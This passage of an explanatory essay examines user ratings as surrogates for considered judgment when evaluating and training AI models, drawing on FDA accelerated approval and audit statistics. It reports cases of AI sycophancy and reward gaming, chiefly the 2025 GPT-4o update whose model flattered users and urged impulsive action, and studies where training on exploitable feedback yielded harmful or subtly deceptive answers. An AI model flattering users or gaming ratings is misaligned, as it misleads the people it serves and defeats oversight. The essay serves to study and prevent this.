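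Other AI models played the users, so the study shows what training can do with exploitable feedback but not how much real feedback is exploitable. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as some small group of users would reward harmful answers. Such a group seems likely to exist, since Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval in conversations that put users' judgment at risk.

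### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case in a real product. OpenAI combined several changes into a single model, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The combined model did well on nearly every measure OpenAI used to decide whether to release it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they partly measured what training had just rewarded, and a model that had learned to win thumbs-up by flattery would be expected to pass them.

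None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good numbers. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give heavy weight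 to long-term satisfaction instead.

In its fuller account, published on 2 May, OpenAI is more cautious about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI reports no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

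Lambert (2025) goes further in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He may well be right, but his main source on the training is OpenAI's own account, so his essay is an interpretation and not further evidence.

The case also shows a limit of testing one change at a time. Good results for each change did not predict the effect of making them all at once. Teams that rely on past changes to judge new ones should therefore treat large combined updates as a separate category, especially when they alter the balance between reward signals.

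Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates. All of these changes make a release depend less on users' first impressions of the model.

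### Ratings given after the consequences

OpenAI plans to weight long-term satisfaction, which raises the question of how to measure it in time to train a model. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences and asking for the rating afterwards. A large language model played the customer in 10,000 training comparisons per task. Some of these simulated customers rated the assistant as soon as they had decided what to buy, while others rated it after learning something about how the purchase had turned out.

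200 people then tried shopping assistants trained each way and rated them before and after learning the outcome. The study also scored their purchases. A product that lacked a feature the person needed scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and the highest score, 1, went to the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
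| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants look equally good by their immediate ratings, but people who used the one trained on immediate ratings would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with the value of the decision for the hindsight-trained assistant (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). The researchers didn't test the difference between these correlations, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that training on a rating can remove the information that made the rating useful.

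The benefit is large, and real people experienced it, but the task was unusually easy to simulate. It had ten scenarios with prewritten replies, and buyers learned only whether the product met a stated requirement. A simulator can check whether a television has the right resolution much more reliably than it can predict how a loan to a brother will turn out.

### Limits, filters and fresh expert feedback

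If noise is the main problem, averaging several ratings helps. In the best-of-16 calculation, averaging four independent ratings cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter and raises the gain in quality from 1.25 to about 1.58. Averaging does not reduce errors that raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty didn't produce better answers for any given distance moved. A team therefore still needs some measure of considered judgment to decide when to stop.

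Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. Adding standard safety data improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in their therapy-style chats, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it replaced an obvious failure with one that was harder to notice. Both remedies could make a team overconfident.

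There is better evidence for updating the reward model during training. This means pausing when the policy starts to over-optimise, collecting new judgments of its current answers, and retraining the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula for reinforcement learning that splitting training into more stages this way would reduce the decline, but would not recover the loss caused by selecting on noisy scores.

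Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert feedback this takes. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan research experiments. A similar model graded each answer, and a stronger model, acting as the expert, reviewed only a few. For comparison, they also had the expert score every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews. They then reported how much of the improvement from full expert scoring each method recovered.

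| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback used to rewrite the grader's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Expert feedback used to retrain the grader | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining the grader clearly worked best. For research plans, rewriting its instructions was no better than using no expert feedback. The expert's written comments also mattered, since over-optimisation began within 200 training steps after every update when the grader learned only from the expert's scores.

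Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between the grader's scores and the expert's. It fell as training went on, though measuring it without much noise took around 1,000 reviews. In some later rounds, the correlation was still positive while the expert's scores were already falling. A team that checked only whether its reward model still agreed with considered ratings could therefore miss when training started to do harm. It would also need to check whether the considered ratings were still rising.

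These results come from one or two training runs per method, and the expert was an AI model giving immediate scores. People's considered judgments would be slower and probably noisier. The version of retraining that needed the fewest expert reviews used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more for each update. If a counsellor spent 20 minutes on each, the first batch alone would take 1,000 hours. Waiting four weeks for users' verdicts would also halt training at every update, so most teams would again have to settle for a quicker target, such as expert reviews or next-day ratings.

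## Deciding how far to rely on the ratings and auditing the decision

Even a well-validated rating will sometimes favour the wrong version, so a team has to decide how much risk it can accept. That depends on what a mistake would cost and what it would cost to check. If a trial of considered judgment would reliably catch the mistake, the trial is worth running when the chance of a mistake is above:

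break-even risk = cost of the trial ÷ cost of an undetected mistake

The cost of the trial includes what users lose by waiting for a real improvement. If a trial costs £15,000 and a bad change would do £30,000 of damage before anyone noticed, the trial is worthwhile only if the change is more likely than not to be bad. If the damage would be £3 million, the trial is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.5%. Few teams can estimate harm to users in pounds this precisely, but a rough estimate is enough to tell these two cases apart.

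### How much evidence each use needs

The following table is a proposal drawn from the methods described so far, not an established standard.

| Use of the rating | Mistakes are minor and easy to undo | Mistakes are serious or hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two systems | A paired study of at least one similar change, in which quick and considered ratings favour the same version | A record of at least 100 similar changes, and a gain above the surrogate threshold effect; otherwise, a trial of considered judgment |
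| Choosing among many candidates | The same paired study, plus considered ratings of the winner | A trial of the winner against the current system |
| Training on the rating | Considered ratings of the model's new answers during training, which stops when they stop rising | Expert or delayed ratings as the main reward, then a trial before release |
| Checking after release | Audits of a small random share of decisions | Audits of a large random share, and a review of every report of serious harm |

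Using ratings to choose among candidates or to train a model requires more evidence than using them for a simple comparison, because both uses favour answers that the rating overvalues. A credible warning from a tester should be able to stop a release whatever the ratings show, as OpenAI decided after an update made its model flatter users.

Mistakes about formatting preferences are mostly minor. Suppose a team wants to know whether users prefer recipes in numbered steps or in paragraphs. Users can see the layout immediately, and the team can reverse the change within a day. The quick rating is close to the true endpoint, so one paired study with next-day ratings should be enough, mainly to check that the preference isn't due to novelty. The wording has to be the same in both versions, or the team will be testing the content too. Training a model on these ratings is riskier, even for formatting,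 because a model rewarded for tidy layouts may drop caveats that don't fit neatly into a list.

Relationship advice is very different. Suppose the team wants to use thumbs-up ratings to choose between two ways of answering people who ask whether to leave their partner. Existing evidence counts against relying on these ratings, since people tend to rate replies more highly when the replies take their side. If bad advice ends a relationship, going back to the old way of answering won't repair it. The person harmed may also be the partner, who never gets to rate the answer.

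For this use, the team should run a trial of considered judgment before any substantial change. The trial should include outside readers as well as users, since a user who has adopted a false belief may still approve of the advice a month later. The team should also leave thumbs ratings from these conversations out of training. Even using low ratings to discard versions is risky, because users may dislike the version that tells them they are wrong.

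The same model usually answers questions about both recipes and relationships. If the team can't confine a friendlier tone to recipes, it has to meet the standard for relationship advice before releasing the change.

### Accelerated approval

Drug regulators have an option between trusting a surrogate and refusing it. The FDA can grant regular approval to a drug based on a validated surrogate. Since 1992 it has also been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs that treat serious conditions and improve a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The Institute for Progress traces the distinction to Robert Temple, who worked at the FDA in the 1980s. Accelerated approval began at the height of the AIDS epidemic, when many patients could not wait for long trials.

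In return for early approval, the manufacturer must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA grants full approval. If it doesn't, or if the manufacturer never runs it, the FDA can withdraw the early approval.

It is less clear how a surrogate moves from "reasonably likely" to "validated". Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, a summary of an expert meeting in October 2025, gives two examples of surrogates whose use doesn't seem to match the strength of the evidence for them. A treatment's effect on the decline in kidney filtration very strongly predicts its effect on kidney failure, but the FDA has accepted this surrogate only in selected studies. Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, although its link to overall survival is weaker.

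### How many approvals were confirmed

Two recent counts cover the whole history of the pathway, and both count each use of a drug separately. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* is by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, by the consultancy Precision AQ, includes one more year of data but leaves out vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies.

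| Count | Approvals | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research, to December 2024 | 344 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) |
| Precision AQ, to December 2025 | 291 | 60% | 14% | 26% |

In both counts, about four in five of the resolved approvals were confirmed. The proportion is the same for cancer drugs alone, for which BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) gives 124 conversions to full approval and 31 withdrawals.

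The final success rate could still fall anywhere from 55%, if all 110 unresolved approvals in the longer list fail, to 87%, if they all succeed. Most of them are simply recent, since the FDA granted 87 of the 110 within the last five years of the count. But some confirmatory trials are late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved using trials with no comparison group. Of the 67 still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials.

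Approvals that are later withdrawn can also last a long time. FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, includes celecoxib for an inherited condition that causes bowel polyps. That approval lasted from 1999 to 2012. Of the 37 withdrawals for which Precision AQ found details, more than half involved a trial that had failed to verify the benefit, and in about a quarter, nobody had run the trial.

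Confirmation is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate in the confirmatory trial too. Of the cancer uses that the FDA judged to have a verified benefit between 1992 and 2017, only 20% had been shown to lengthen life. Some of the others may have helped patients in different ways, but a second surrogate can't show whether the first one predicted survival.

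A software company could make the same mistake by releasing a chatbot because thumbs-up ratings rose, then citing increased use as confirmation that the decision was right.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of being wrong

People who favour wider use of surrogates argue that strict validation also harms people. ICER's *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. Merck, which makes the cancer drug Keytruda, credits the pathway with making the drug available about three years sooner.

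The Institute for Progress adds that slow trials discourage research. It cites a 2015 study estimating that bringing a cancer treatment to market one year sooner would increase research investment by 7–23%. Its main example of excessive caution is the 12 years it took to qualify bone density as a surrogate.

Critics reply that speed is valuable only if the drugs work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that the FDA's public list of more than 200 accepted surrogates doesn't show how strong the evidence is for each one. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, because it slightly increased a muscle protein. The agency later approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate, before any completed study had confirmed a benefit.

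Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is a notorious case. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although several large trials of other treatments had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

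Naci and colleagues offer the most useful evidence on both sides because they estimated benefits and costs for the same patients. About 179,000 people on Medicare received cancer drugs through accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year gained. But 17% of patients took drugs for uses that later lost approval, and only 45% took drugs for uses with a proven survival benefit. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained.

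A policy of acting early can do a lot of good even if many individual decisions turn out badly, because a few large successes may outweigh the failures. This is a reasonable argument for provisional approval, but not for leaving the failures on the market.

The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. Institute for Progress complains that the FDA demands the most of new surrogates and the least of old ones, which it rarely re-examines. The Federation of American Scientists wants the agency to reassess every listed surrogate each year and retire those that fail. For AI companies, the closest equivalent to an old surrogate is probably the thumbs-up button, which became a standard measure because it was easy to add to a product, before anyone had checked how well it predicted considered judgment.

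Skipping the true endpoint is harder to justify for a chatbot than for a cancer drug. A survival trial can take years, and patients may die in the meantime. A four-week trial of an assistant delays a release by about a month, and users usually have a working version already. The delay matters much more when a company makes hundreds of small changes, because it can't run a full trial of each. Provisional release makes the most sense for those changes, as long as the company collects considered ratings for some of them.

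The drug record also suggests how to run a provisional release. Friends of Cancer Research notes that recruiting patients for a confirmatory trial can become difficult once they can get the drug outside it, and recent policy encourages manufacturers to have the trial under way before approval. A chatbot team has a similar problem if it gives everyone the new version, because no comparison group is left. It should therefore keep a random group of users on the old version from the first day and set an expiry date, after which the old version returns unless considered ratings support the new one.

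### How acting on a rating hides its failures

A company that releases changes without measuring considered judgment stops learning whether those releases were good. Suppose it releases any change that raises thumbs-up by at least five points and measures considered judgment only for the rest. The rule works well for a year, until developers find a friendlier style that raises thumbs-up by eight points but scores worse on considered judgment. Every change in that style clears the threshold, so the company never tests one. The results for the changes it does test, which gained less than five points, look the same as before.

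Drug regulation has a similar gap. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades. Most were regular approvals based on surrogates, and such approvals don't automatically require a confirmatory trial. The researchers warn that this "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials". If one of those surrogates is misleading, there may be no later trial to reveal it.

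Schultzberg considers a company that ships, tests or drops changes according to an evaluation score, and proves that its test results are compatible with any failure rate, from zero to 100%, among the changes it ships without testing. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because none of them covers those changes.

The remedy is to pick some of those changes at random and measure their effects anyway. If staff chose which changes to audit, they would tend to pick ones that already looked suspicious, or avoid their own. An audit needn't delay a release, because most users can receive the new version while a small random group keeps the old one. A company with enough users can request the same number of considered ratings from each group.

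Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes each round and ships about 19 of them based on the score alone. The shipping rule allows a 10% risk of failure, and at first only about 6% of shipped changes fail to help. From the seventh round, the largest gains in the score stop bringing the expected benefits to users, as might happen if developers learned to game the score.

| | Without audits | With audits of 40% of shipped changes |
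|---|---|---|
| What the company monitors | Changes that it still tests | Shipped changes chosen at random |
| Runs that detect the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Typical delay before detection | Usually never detected | 3.5 rounds |

Without audits, 31% of shipped changes fail after the seventh round, or about six per round. The company would still believe its risk was at most 10%.

The company's response to a bad audit also matters. Across the rounds after the problem began, the unaudited rule shipped 59 harmful changes per run. Using the audits only to update the rule reduced this to 31, but the share of shipped changes that failed rose to 36%. Going back to testing everything after an audit alarm reduced the number to 23. These figures come from one invented scenario with a high audit rate of 40%. A lower rate would also work, but more slowly, and Schultzberg does not determine the best rate.

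The company may want to audit some of the changes it drops as well, in case users would have come to appreciate them.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose a team wants to show that fewer than 10% of its releases fail, meaning that they don't improve considered judgment. If the true failure rate were 10%, each randomly chosen release would have a 90% chance of passing its audit. The chance that 29 would all pass is:

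0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If the failure rate were 10%, the chance of finding no failures in 29 audits would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. This is below 5%, so 29 audits without a failure rule out a failure rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence. With 28 audits the chance is 5.2%, which is slightly too high. The same calculation gives the number of audits needed for other limits on the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Audits needed, with no failures |
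|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If every audit passes, the number needed to rule out a given failure rate is about three divided by that rate. If one audit fails, the team needs 46 in total to rule out a rate of 10%. The team has to choose its plan in advance, because if it keeps auditing until it gets 29 passes in a row, it will eventually succeed even with a bad rule.

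A rule with a true failure rate of 5%, half the 10% limit, would pass all 29 audits only 23% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 10%, the team would need nearly 200 audits and would have to allow some failures. Even 29 audits would take almost three years at a company that releases 50 changes a year on ratings and audits one in five.

The calculation also assumes that audits catch every failure. If they catch only 80% of failures, the team needs 36 clean audits instead of 29. Missed failures are a serious problem for small changes, because even with 1,250 considered ratings per version, a change that lowers approval by half a point will often appear to raise it.

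When effects are this small, a team learns more by comparing the average benefit of audited releases with the predicted average than by counting failures. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, the predicted gain is 0.38 points. If the audited changes average much less than that, the rule is probably no longer working, even if the team can't tell which changes failed.

For relationship advice, the team should also audit individual conversations. A failure might be a conversation where an independent reviewer finds that the advice led to serious harm. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% would be almost useless, since nobody would accept serious harm in one conversation in ten. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, the team would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. The team can't count users who don't reply as passes, because those who were harmed may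 be the least likely to answer.

### When to validate again

Even blood pressure, one of the best surrogates in medicine, needs new evidence when the type of treatment changes. A meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants found that larger falls in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes and deaths. Yet Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) say in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* that more evidence is needed before assuming the same for renal denervation, which lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves around the kidneys.

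A team should decide in advance which events will make it stop relying on its earlier validation.

| Event | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new user group, such as teenagers or speakers of another language | They may use the rating button differently or be easier to mislead | Run a paired study in that group |
| A new domain, such as medical questions | Users may be less able to spot errors | Treat the rating as a candidate surrogate again |
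| A new training method or reward signal | The model may learn new ways to win approval | Collect considered ratings of the trained model's answers |
| A new rating button, question or AI judge | The surrogate itself has changed | Compare old and new ratings, then test the new one against considered judgment |
| An unusually large gain in ratings | Past changes offer little evidence about gains of that size | Run a trial before release |
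| A large update that combines several changes | Changes that are harmless separately may do harm together | Test the whole update |
| A failed audit, or a lower average benefit than predicted | The rating may have stopped working | Return to measuring considered judgment |

A failed audit doesn't prove that the rating has stopped working, since a rule with a 5% failure rate is expected to fail some audits. The team should decide beforehand how many failures it will tolerate. It should also schedule a full review to take place even if nothing on the list happens, because users' habits and expectations can change gradually.

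### What a developer should disclose

Readers can't judge a decision based on a surrogate if they don't know that it was one. Manyara and colleagues developed a checklist of 11 items for reports of trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. They cite an analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of 109 such reports discussed whether the surrogate was valid. A company that announces a new model because "users preferred it" could adapt the checklist as follows:

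- State that the result is based on quick ratings, and name the considered judgment they are meant to predict.
- Explain why the company used quick ratings, such as to save time or money.
- Describe the evidence that the ratings are valid, or admit that there isn't any, and say whether it covers these users, topics and kinds of change.
- Say whether the study was large enough to show a gain that predicts better considered judgment.
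- If the main score combines several ratings, report the effect on each.
- Discuss whether the study was long and large enough to reveal likely harms.
- Say how and when the company will check the result against considered judgment.
- Say whether participants knew that the study used a surrogate, and how other researchers can get any paired data.

Telling participants seems to be the least common of these in medicine. Manyara and colleagues could not find a good example of it in any published trial report, so they adapted one from a trial protocol.

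The checklist covers only reporting, so a company could complete it honestly while relying on a poor surrogate. It also comes too late to stop a company from choosing its surrogate after seeing the results. A companion checklist for trial plans, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024), is more useful for preventing this. It also encourages researchers to collect data on the true endpoint even when the trial is too small to give a clear answer, because later validation studies can combine the data. An AI company could gradually build the record of past changes it needs by collecting a few hundred considered ratings in each experiment.

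Both checklists are for single trials, so a company that makes many decisions on ratings should also report its audits. It should state how many releases it made on ratings alone, how it chose which to audit, and how many audits it planned, completed and failed. Without the planned number, readers can't tell whether the company abandoned audits that were going badly.
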